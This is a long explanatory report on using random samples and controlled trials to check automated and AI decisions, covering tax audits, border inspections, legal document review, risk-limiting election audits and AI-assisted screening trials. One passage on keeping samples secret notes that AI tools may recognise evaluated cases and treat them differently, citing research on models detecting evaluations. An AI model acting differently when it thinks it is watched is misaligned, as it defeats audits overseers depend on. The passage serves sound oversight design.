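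The IRS also tries to estimate what its examiners miss, using a technique called detection controlled estimation. Its analysts compare how much different examiners find, work out what the best examiner would have found, and raise the total accordingly. The technique generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income. For 2014–2016 it raised the estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so almost half of the published figure is tax that no examiner found. The technique can't correct for schemes that every examiner overlooks, and an examiner who wrongly reports noncompliance may inflate the result. In a pilot, the agency's specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and its ordinary research examiners separately screened returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different issues.

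A sample of 4,000 is also too small for some questions. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. All else equal, that makes the margin of error for this group more than twice as wide (√5 is about 2.2). The IRS is exploring whether it can fill such gaps with data from its ordinary audits. But the agency selects returns for those audits because it expects to find errors, so using that data would bring back the problem of selective labels unless analysts know each return's chance of selection.

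For tax year 2019, the IRS drew 4,000 returns by the old method and 4,000 with the AI models, which gave it a good opportunity to test the new design. But it abandoned the old method before the results were in, and when GAO reported in May 2024, the IRS had no written plan for evaluating the new one. Random audit results also arrive late. The IRS published its estimates for 2014–2016 in October 2022, and an algorithm could have gone through several versions by then.

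### One set of audits for revenue and measurement

The IRS has traditionally kept its random audits separate from the ones that raise money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both. The team included IRS staff, and its method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model trained on past audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
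2. The agency may audit a few returns with the highest predictions outright.
3. A formula turns the predictions for the rest into weights. The agency sets how strongly the weights favour high predictions. At one extreme, every return gets nearly the same weight, and at the other almost all the weight goes to the riskiest returns.
4. The method groups returns with similar weights into strata, and gives each stratum a chance of selection in proportion to its average weight.
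5. For each audit, a random draw picks a stratum, and a second draw picks a return within it.
6. To estimate the average underpayment, analysts divide each audit's result by that return's chance of selection.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on the National Research Program's own audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited taxpayers as the whole population. Each year, the method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the audit results a year later. They ran every method 20 times on different subsets of the data. The table gives some of the results. "Average error" is the error that remains after averaging the 20 runs, and "spread" is the standard deviation between runs.

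| How the method chose returns | Tax found | Average error in estimating the gap | Spread | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Always the highest prediction | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest prediction, with some at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
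| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits, and nearly as much as always auditing the returns with the highest predictions. Its estimate of the tax gap was almost exactly right on average. It also audited fewer honest taxpayers than the random sample, in which more than half of the audits led to little or no change.

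A method that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. The square root of the sum of the squares of the average error and the spread gives the error for a typical run. This is about 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling at its best setting for revenue, 19% for always choosing the highest prediction, 15% for random audits and 10% for the mixed method in the third row. A body that needs one usable figure this year might reasonably prefer the mixed method, which estimates the gap with a model.

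Henderson and colleagues argue that a model-based estimate with no guarantee against bias is unacceptable for many public purposes. This concern is reasonable because the agency can reduce random scatter by auditing more returns, but a bias may persist, and nobody can measure it without a random sample. The steadier setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling gives up $1 million in revenue to reduce the spread.

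The study was a simulation that used about 10,000 returns a year, drawn from an existing random sample. Henderson and colleagues warn that always choosing the returns with the highest predictions may explore too little in a larger population. The research audits were also close to line-by-line examinations, whereas ordinary IRS audits cover particular issues. If the agency used one set of audits for both purposes, it would have to make them more thorough or accept an estimate that leaves out whatever they didn't cover.

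### Random searches at the border

The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) uses random searches to estimate how often travellers and cargo bring in forbidden plants, food or pests. The program, Agricultural Quarantine Inspection Monitoring, grew out of the Government Performance and Results Act, a 1993 law that requires federal agencies to measure their results. Engstrom and Ho cite quality audits under the same law as a close analogue of their benchmarking scheme.

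Port staff draw the sample, and agriculture specialists from Customs and Border Protection carry out most of the inspections. Most airports sample 300 customs declarations a month at each terminal, according to APHIS's *AQIM Program Fiscal Year Summary Report* for 2025. Land crossings sample at least 10 vehicles a day and can use a random time generator to decide when. Officers must search all the baggage by hand, including bags they would normally wave through. The rules don't explicitly ban AI, but it has little role in a full hand search.

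In fiscal year 2025, officers found quarantine material in 9% of random air passenger samples, 9% of vehicle samples at the southern border and 1% of mail samples. The rate for vehicles at the northern border was 20%, up from 10% two years earlier. If officers had searched only suspicious vehicles, better targeting alone could have explained the rise.

The samples give more precise estimates for passengers than for cargo. At a rate of 9%, a terminal that samples 300 declarations a month has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points after one month and 0.9 after a year. A seaport, however, checks only two containers a week for each type of cargo in its sample, or 104 a year. By the rule of three, a port that finds no problems in a year can conclude only that its rate is probably below about 3%. The national rate for wood packaging, which can carry insects, was 2% in 2025, so finding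 no problems is weak evidence that a port is doing better than average. Inspectors open only some of the boxes in a sampled shipment. APHIS's *Agricultural Quarantine Inspection Monitoring (AQIM) Handbook* (2024) has tables for this based on the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance of including a bad box when boxes are drawn without replacement.

Because the ports draw their own samples, they could favour easy cases. APHIS has some rules against this. If a container drawn for the wood packaging check turns out to hold no wood, for example, officers must keep it in the sample and record a negative result. The agency also has a set of questions for ports about how they ensure randomness and limit bias. But ports draw only from a list of cargo that leaves out, among other things, frozen goods, seeds and shipments that inspectors cleared abroad.

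In 2018, APHIS suspended random truck checks at six of the nine southern land ports in the cargo program, including Laredo, Nogales and Otay Mesa, to test a risk-based sampling protocol. The test has finished, but the checks remain suspended until further notice. APHIS therefore no longer has its usual independent measure of the cargo arriving at those six ports.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have a similar problem in lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over everything relevant in its files, which can run to millions of emails. They use software to find the documents likely to be relevant and leave the rest unread. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many are relevant, as in the example of the 10,000 cleared cases. The test is joining or even replacing older methods of checking the software, according to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All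 Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in electronic evidence.

People are poor judges of how much they have missed. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found 20% on average. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may have made the search feel thorough.

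The software under test often draws the sample. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for a widely used review platform, describes how the program randomly samples the discard pile, with a sample size that depends on the confidence level and margin of error the user chooses. Lawyers for the side handing over the documents usually read the sample.

An elusion test covers only the documents the software left unread, so on its own it can overestimate how much the whole process found, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out. Suppose there are 100 relevant documents. The software passes 80 of them to the reviewers, who recognise 60 and wrongly reject 20. An elusion test will find evidence of the 20 that the software missed, and the lawyers will calculate that they found 60 out of 80, or 75%, when they actually found 60 out of 100. Sampling the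 documents that people have already read as well would correct the estimate.

A US court used this remedy in a lawsuit over chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018). According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, the order required a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that went unread because the software had not selected them. An expert in the case reviewed the whole sample without knowing which group each document came from, which tested both the software and the first reviewers. The order also gave each side seven days to raise concerns about the other's software, with a special master or the court settling disputes. When a regulator samples its own cleared cases, there is no opposing party with a similar reason to demand a proper test.

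Rare cases remain a difficulty. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a set of guidelines for practitioners, has about 11 pages on the size of the "recall negative sample" and 3 on the sizes of all the other samples.

### Keeping the sample secret

A sample measures ordinary performance only if nobody treats its cases differently. A firm with two weeks' notice of an inspection can tidy up, whereas an airline passenger chosen for a bag search has no time to repack. If random inspections come with a different letter or form from targeted ones, firms will also learn which visits are random. An inspectorate can avoid this by using the same notice and procedure for both. Where possible, examiners shouldn't know which cases are random either, because they may look less carefully at a case they know the algorithm cleared.

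The AI tool should also be unable to tell which cases were sampled. If it can, it may process them differently, and the sample will then overstate or understate its reliability on the rest. This is a realistic worry. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish test transcripts from real use far better than chance, though less well than people could.

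The simplest protection is to draw the sample after the AI has recorded its decision on every case. The sample then doesn't exist when the AI makes its decisions, so no one can recognise it, and it consists of real cases instead of specially written tests. Staff must choose a hold-out set beforehand, because they have to remove its cases before the AI sees them. If the vendor or the firms learn which cases are in it, they can still gain an advantage, for example by preparing those files with unusual care.

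Whoever draws the sample should have no stake in the result and should be able to prove afterwards that the selection was random. Some election officials, for example, roll dice in public to generate the random numbers that determine which ballots they check by hand.

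## Hand audits of machine-counted ballots

The risk-limiting audit, which several American states use after elections, is the most fully developed manual check on an automated system. Scanners count the paper ballots, then officials draw some at random and inspect them by hand. They keep drawing until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the election.

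Ballot scanners are simpler than the AI tools regulators use, but they raise the same problem. A machine has processed a large number of items, nobody can prove that it made no serious mistakes, and people have time to check only a few of its results.

### The risk limit

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. The limit applies whether the error came from bugs, broken equipment, badly configured machines or fraud. With a 5% limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects it.

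The risk limit is sometimes confused with the chance that a certified result is wrong, which is much smaller because most reported outcomes are right. If 1 outcome in 1,000 were wrong and officials audited them all with a 5% limit, at most 1 in 20,000 would still be wrong afterwards. An audit can't overturn a correct outcome if people count accurately, because only a full hand count can change a result.

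### Polling the ballots with BRAVO

The simplest and most widely tried method is BRAVO, according to Stark (2022). It comes from a 2012 paper by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, and adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. It is a ballot-polling audit, which means that officials need to know only the reported result and not how the machine read any particular ballot. With two candidates and a 5% risk limit, it works as follows:

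1. Officials start a running number at 1. They call the winner's reported share of the valid votes s.
2. They draw a ballot at random, read it and return it to the pool.
3. If the ballot is for the reported winner, they multiply the running number by 2s. If it is for the loser, they multiply by 2(1 − s). They skip ballots without a valid vote.
4. They stop when the number reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit. Until then they draw again, and they can switch to a full hand count at any point.

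In a 55–45 race, each ballot for the winner multiplies the number by 1.10 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.90. If the first three ballots are for the winner, the loser and the winner, the number goes to 1.10, then 0.99, then 1.089. After 100 ballots that split 55 to 45, it is about 1.65. At the same split, it is about 4.5 after 300 ballots and just over 20 after 600, so the audit stops. If the ballots split evenly instead, each pair with one ballot for each candidate multiplies the number by 0.99, and after 600 ballots it has fallen to about 0.05.

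The threshold of 20 works because the running number behaves like a gambler's money. If the election was really a tie, half the ballots multiply the number by 1.10 and half by 0.90, so the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit at $20 would leave with more than $1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. If the reported winner lost, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller. Because the limit covers the chance of *ever* reaching 20, officials can check the number after every ballot without adding to the risk.

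Logarithms give the expected sample size. Each ballot in the 55–45 race adds, on average, 0.55 × ln 1.10 + 0.45 × ln 0.90, or about 0.0050, to the logarithm of the running number. The audit can stop when that logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 3.0 / 0.0050 = 600 ballots. In a 51–49 race each ballot adds only about 0.0002 on average, so the audit needs about 15,000. The expected sample size is approximately 2 × ln(1/risk limit) / m², where m is the margin as a fraction of the votes, so halving the margin quadruples the sample.

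When the margin is wide, the number of ballots cast hardly affects how many an audit must check. Lindeman and Stark calculate that officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California at a 10% risk limit by reading about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast.

These figures are averages, so an audit with an unlucky sample needs more ballots. According to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), a first sample of the average size is enough only slightly more than half the time. For a 90% chance of finishing in one round, officials would need to draw two to four times as many ballots, or 1,200 to 2,400 in the 55–45 race.

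BRAVO can also waste a lot of work when the machine count has the right winner but the wrong share. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a 50,000-ballot race with a reported split of 70–30 and a true split of 60–40. The multipliers are then 1.4 and 0.6, and because only 60% of the ballots are for the winner, the running number tends to shrink. The audit will probably end in a full count that confirms the winner. Lindeman and Stark guard against this by using a share slightly below the reported one, which makes the usual sample somewhat larger.

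### Comparing ballots one at a time

In a ballot-comparison audit, officials draw individual ballots and compare their own reading of each one with the machine's. This method requires far fewer ballots. The table assumes a 5% risk limit, a correct reported result, a valid vote on every ballot and no discrepancies in the comparison sample.

| Reported result | Ballots in a BRAVO audit (average) | Ballots in a comparison audit |
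|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | about 150 | about 31 |
| 55–45 | about 600 | about 62 |
| 52–48 | about 3,750 | about 156 |
| 51–49 | about 15,000 | about 311 |

A polling audit uses the votes on a sample of ballots to check the result. In a 55–45 race, 45% of the ballots favour the loser even if the machine made no mistakes, so officials have to detect a slight majority. A comparison audit looks for the machine's mistakes, which should be rare. For a 55–45 result to be wrong, mistakes must have inflated the margin by at least 10% of the ballots. Each misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so the machine must have misread at least 5% of them. A random sample of 62 ballots would have at most about a 4% chance (0.95⁶²) of including none of those. In a 51–49 race the machine must have misread at least 1%, and a sample of 311 gives about the same chance of missing them all (0.99³¹¹).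 Halving the margin therefore only doubles the sample needed.

Discrepancies make the audit longer. If the machine credited the winner with a ballot cast for the loser, it overstated the margin by two votes. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule, one such ballot adds about 350 ballots to the sample when the margin is 2%, which more than doubles the 311 in the table. If the machine missed a faint mark for the loser, the overstatement is one vote and adds about 70. Officials expect a few faint marks, but a working scanner should almost never give one candidate's vote to another.

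This efficiency requires the system to report how it read every ballot, and officials must be able to find the matching sheet of paper among millions. In 2011, the machines in Merced County, California, could not produce such records. A doctoral student wrote software to read images of all 7,120 ballots, and the county published his readings before anyone drew the sample, so that nobody could change them later. Officials then compared 198 random ballots with his readings and found no differences. Since his software and the official machines produced the same winners, the check covered both results.

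### American practice after the November 2026 elections

Colorado began regular statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, and they remain the best-known example. Teams from both parties read randomly selected ballots and enter the votes into a state audit tool, which compares them with the machine's record. In November 2026 voters cast 2,738,648 ballots, and counties certified their results only after the audit, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026).

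Georgia conducted a risk-limiting audit of the 2020 presidential election "by means of a full hand tally" (Verified Voting, 2023) because the margin was so narrow. Joe Biden won the state by about 12,000 votes in 5 million, or 0.24%, and the BRAVO approximation gives a sample of about a million ballots for a race that close. The hand tally confirmed his win.

After the 2026 midterms, Georgia audited 20 contests at a 5% risk limit, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Officials hand-counted 1,050,204 ballots, about a quarter of those cast, and about 0.02% of the votes they read did not match the reported results. The audit was large partly because Georgia draws whole batches, which averaged 1,750 ballots each. Lindeman and Stark note that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.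 Pennsylvania also audits batches. In 2026 it checked the governor's race, the only contested statewide race on the ballot, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

Texas started its first mandatory statewide audit on 18 November 2026, after a five-year lead-in. The state chose the US Senate race, in which voters had cast about 10 million ballots, and officials selected the sample by rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026).

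The Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) lists 16 states that use or allow risk-limiting audits as of June 2026. The other 34 states and the District of Columbia have no applicable law.

| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Law requires the audits | Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas, Virginia |
| State conducts them under a directive | Pennsylvania |
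| Law or official rules allow them | California, Ohio, Oregon, Washington |
| Pilot in 2026, requirement from 2027 | Connecticut |
| Pilots only | Indiana, Michigan, New Jersey |

Some states check a fixed share of ballots instead, or recheck close races. Wyoming had its counties hand-count 5% of the ballots for certain offices in 2026. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that auditors in Campbell County found ten discrepancies and traced all of them to the people counting. In Kansas, audits of three close statewide races changed the totals by fewer than 100 votes, against margins of 5,600 to 11,100. Officials blamed voters who had circled a name or half-filled an oval, according to HPPR's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026). A fixed share can be a sensible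 test of the machines, but it doesn't limit the risk of confirming a wrong result, because it may be too small for a very close race. It may also be far larger than a landslide needs.

States also use software to check machine counts. Georgia hires a company to reread images of the ballots, and Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2025) describes its use of optical character recognition, which turns printed text into data. After the 2026 midterms this audit covered all 1,155 contests and found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). A hand audit of that many contests would be expensive. But if an image is wrong, the second program will misread the ballot too, and only someone who looks at the paper ballot can find the error. In 2025 the Maryland General Assembly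 required a risk-limiting audit after every statewide election and made the state's automated software audit optional.

### How a ballot audit can fail

A hand count is only as accurate as the paper ballots. In many American polling places, voters choose candidates on a touch screen, and the machine prints the ballot. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, every hand count will repeat the error.

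Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested how often voters notice errors on machine-printed ballots. They had 241 people vote in a realistic polling place, on real voting machines altered to put an error on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots at all, and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. More people noticed when poll workers told them to check the printout or when they had a written list of their choices, but the researchers doubted this would be enough in a close election.

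Suppose 100,000 people vote this way and a faulty machine switches 1,000 votes from one candidate to the other, moving the margin by two percentage points. If 6.6% of the affected voters complained, that would be about 66 people. Poll workers could easily attribute the complaints to voters' own mistakes, and a risk-limiting audit would then confirm the wrong winner.

Georgia's printed ballots carry both a QR code and readable text. The scanners count the code, which voters can't read, and auditors count the text, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The audit can reveal a mismatch between the code and the text, but not whether the text matches what the voter chose. Georgia has banned using the codes for the official count but has delayed the change until January 2027.

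Poor custody can also defeat the audit. If someone removes, adds or swaps ballots before the draw, the sample comes from the altered ballots instead of the ones voters cast. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check custody first, because without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, the audit "might be mere theater". Officials also need a manifest, a list of every batch and the number of ballots in it, because a ballot missing from the manifest can't be selected.

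Republican representatives in six Colorado counties refused to sign the 2026 midterm results (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). In Boulder County they objected that the audit covered only races "won by wide margins" and that the board that certifies the results could not examine the chain of custody or software security. One of them said he was not claiming any evidence of wrongdoing, and the refusals did not affect the outcome.

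The objection about wide margins has some merit. A risk-limiting audit tests whether the right candidate won, not whether the machine is accurate. With a 12-point margin, as in the Texas Senate race, a comparison audit at a 5% risk limit needs only about 52 ballots. If the machine had misread 1% of all ballots, the audit would have a 59% chance (0.99⁵²) of finding no misread ballots. That error rate couldn't change the result of a 12-point race, but it might change the result of a close one further down the same ballot.

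An audit can also fail because nobody has to act on it or because it comes too late. Under Lindeman and Stark's design, the hand count replaces the reported outcome. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 394* (2026) would require a manual recount of every ballot for an office if its audit is inconclusive. Virginia's 2022 law requires counties and cities to finish the audit before certification, and Pennsylvania's counties had to finish theirs by 19 November 2026, four days before their certification deadline. If officials audit after the result is final, or run a pilot with no legal force, they can find an error and still leave the wrong person in office.

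### Which conditions a case review can meet

Ballot audits work when officials have a record that the software did not produce, sample it at random, set the stopping rule before they look, and must check more if the result is poor. Regulators and courts could meet some of these conditions fairly easily.

Lindeman and Stark want voting systems to be "software independent", meaning that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots achieve this if voters have checked them, because they are a record independent of the software. A court has a similar record in the parties' filings and the audio of its hearings, as long as it keeps the audio after an AI system has transcribed it. A regulator has the original documents, but if an inspector's only notes on an interview are an AI summary, nobody can check the summary. If nobody has visited a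 firm, there is no record to check until an inspector goes there.

Ballot-style audits also require records that have a correct reading. Officials agree on rules for stray marks before a ballot audit starts, and a second look settles most disputes, as it did in Wyoming. But two competent examiners may read the same file and disagree about whether a firm broke the law. Ballot-style audits therefore suit AI tasks with checkable answers, such as transcribing a hearing or copying a figure from a form, much better than judgements about risk or credibility.

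**A random draw** is the easiest condition to meet. A regulator can freeze the AI's decisions, number the cases and roll dice in public to produce a seed, the starting value from which a published formula generates the sample. Anyone with the seed and the numbered list can repeat the draw. Courts often have public dockets, but a regulator's list of cases is usually confidential, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the list is complete and that staff examined the cases drawn.

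The margin in an election determines how much error is tolerable, but a regulator must choose its own tolerance. Suppose it promises that no more than 2% of the cases its AI clears contain violations, and expects the true rate to be 0.5%. It can adapt BRAVO by starting with the number 1, multiplying it by 0.995/0.98 for each clean case and by 0.005/0.02 for each violation, and stopping if it reaches 20. If the true rate is 2% or more, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

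The audit can stop after 198 cases if it finds no violations. Each violation divides the test statistic by four, and it takes about 91 more clean cases to make up for it. If the true violation rate is 0.5%, the audit takes about 370 cases on average. The regulator should publish the 2% violation threshold and the 5% risk limit before drawing the sample, since managers who see a poor sample first will be tempted to relax them.

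Even a successful audit of this kind would provide less assurance than an election audit, because each wrongly cleared case may leave someone in danger, while a misread ballot does no harm if the right candidate still wins.

**The power to escalate.** Election results stay provisional until certification, which gives officials time to correct them. A regulator could hold back a batch of decisions until a sample passes an audit, though not when people are waiting for urgent help. It can usually still inspect a firm it has cleared, unless a time limit has expired. Courts have less room, because a final judgment generally stands unless a party appeals. A court could audit AI summaries before judges rely on them, or stop using the tool for future cases. Engstrom and Ho left open who should decide to withdraw a tool. A regulator could settle this in advance by naming the official who must act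 and setting a deadline.

That official would also need staff. Wyoming's counters included small business owners and other locals, who could quickly learn to read a ballot, but few such people could decide a tax or safety case. If a trained reviewer can finish two files a day, 50 reviewers would need 100 working days to redo 10,000 cases by hand. A regulator could reduce the work by starting with the kinds of cases where the sample showed the most errors, but it would still need far more reviewers than the audit requires.

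## Comparing reviewers with and without AI

Checking a random sample of the cases an algorithm cleared shows what it missed, but not whether staff who use the AI do better work than staff who don't. To find that out, an oversight body has to run reviews with and without AI during the same period on comparable cases, as medical researchers do when they test a drug against the usual treatment.

### Setting up the comparison

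An oversight body can randomise cases or reviewers. If it randomises cases, a random draw decides whether the reviewer sees the AI's output for each case, and the same people review cases with and without AI. A strict reviewer is strict in both groups, so strictness doesn't distort the result. But someone who has seen the AI's output in hundreds of cases may start to judge the remaining cases much as the AI would.

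If the body randomises reviewers, each person works either with or without AI throughout, which prevents this carry-over. But reviewers differ a lot. In Chicago, the strictest group of food inspectors cited critical violations at 17 times the rate of the most lenient group, and differences of that size among 20 reviewers could easily hide the effect of the AI. A body with enough staff can give the same file to one reviewer with AI and one without, which removes the differences between cases but means reviewing those files twice.

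Unassisted reviewers must not see the AI's output in any form, including pre-filled fields or a queue the AI has sorted. The AI should still process their cases and store its answers where the reviewers cannot open them. The oversight body can then compare people alone, people with AI, and the AI alone.

Before the trial starts, the body should write down what counts as an error, how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, how long the trial will run and how large a difference would change its policy. Otherwise managers can choose whichever result suits them. If a body tracks 20 unrelated measures and the AI has no effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

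### Finding out who was right

Suppose 1,000 files each get one decision with AI and one without, and every decision is either "violation" or "no violation". The two decisions differ on 100 files. One decision in each of those pairs must be wrong, but the 10% disagreement rate doesn't show which. If the assisted reviewers were wrong on 20 of the 100 files and the unassisted reviewers on 80, AI-assisted review makes 60 fewer errors. If those numbers are reversed, it makes 60 more. An office that treats the unaided decision as correct by default can never find that AI-assisted review is more accurate.

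Suppose reviewers with and without AI decide the same 1,000 files and disagree on 100. A third reviewer can find out which group did better by reading only those 100. On the other 900, both groups were right or both were wrong, so they made the same number of errors. The third reviewer should work without AI, decide each file before seeing either group's decision, and not know which decision came from which group. Both groups may have missed violations in the 900, so the third reviewer also has to read a random sample of those files to estimate a miss rate.

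*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a form of third review used in ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a preset level, the scan went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI this way worked better than using the two radiologists alone. The conference did not review scans that neither the radiologists nor the AI had flagged, so it could not reveal cancers they had all missed.

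Later events can reveal reviewers' mistakes. A cancer may cause symptoms a year after a clear scan, or a site may have an accident after an inspector passes it. Such outcomes don't depend on any reviewer's opinion, but they take time to appear, and the decision itself can prevent them.

### A judge with and without a risk score

The clearest example from an oversight body is a trial that Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and others ran in a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either releases the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime, and a further rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half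 of the cases and neither in the rest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether the recommendation reduced errors, which they defined as releasing someone who would go on to be arrested for a new crime, or setting cash bail for someone who wouldn't. Bail decisions produce selective labels, but random assignment makes it possible to measure the *difference* in errors without knowing either group's error rate. The numbers in this table are invented:

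| Group of 1,000 defendants | Signature bond, new arrest | Signature bond, no new arrest | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the recommendation | 160 | 640 | 200 |
| Judge with the recommendation | 150 | 630 | 220 |

With the recommendation, the judge released 10 fewer people wrongly and 10 fewer correctly. Because the groups were formed by chance, they contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble, so 10 more of those people must have received cash bail they didn't need. The total number of errors therefore stayed the same.

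An inspectorate could do the same with inspectors who choose visits with and without a risk score. Both groups of firms would contain about the same number of violators, so each extra violator the assisted inspectors found would be one fewer missed. The comparison works only if inspectors look equally hard at every firm they visit, whether or not they have seen a high score.

The real trial's data covered 1,891 first arrests. When the judge did not see the formula's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the error rate. Following the formula in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, and so would following Llama 3, an open-source language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same information.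 They found that the judge alone is clearly preferable to the formula alone if one considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the data don't settle which is better.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The trial measured arrests rather than offending, and Llama 3 is far behind current models. The judge alternated between cases with and without the formula's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make carry-over less likely, but they couldn't rule out that the formula influenced the judge in cases without the recommendation.

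### Mammograms read with and without AI

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial, was much larger and used a better outcome measure. It is only an analogy for oversight work, since the radiologists were looking for disease and not checking anyone's conduct. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the unassisted arm, two radiologists read each scan (standard double reading). In the other arm, AI software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

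The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

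The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than usual. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher, so AI-supported screening met this criterion. But the data are also compatible with no difference, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI arm also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. Counting interval cancers as misses, radiologists using AI missed 1.55 of about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly 20%, while those without it missed 1.76 of 6.76, or 26%. That difference was statistically significant, and both arms correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The miss rates overstate the AI's benefit if some of the extra cancers would never have caused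 harm, because each one raises the number found without reducing the number that turned up later.

Screen-reading work fell by 44.2%, partly because one radiologist read most scans instead of two. The trial can't separate the effect of this change from that of the AI's help in spotting cancers, because the AI arm received both. A regulator with one examiner per file couldn't expect a similar reduction.

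MASAI also fixed the timing of its results in advance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, its protocol defined three analyses. After 80,033 women, the AI arm had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, against 5.1 in the control arm. The difference narrowly missed significance, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined. The interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined. Few oversight bodies keep the same version of an AI tool for that long.

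### Amsterdam's missing comparison group

Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check on applications for welfare benefits. The case is close to oversight work because the city's enforcement staff investigate applicants. Caseworkers normally screen applications first and pass suspicious ones to an investigator. The model was meant to improve this screening, so that the city would open fewer investigations and a higher share of them would lead to rejection.

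Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. After the city reweighted the training data, most of that gap disappeared.

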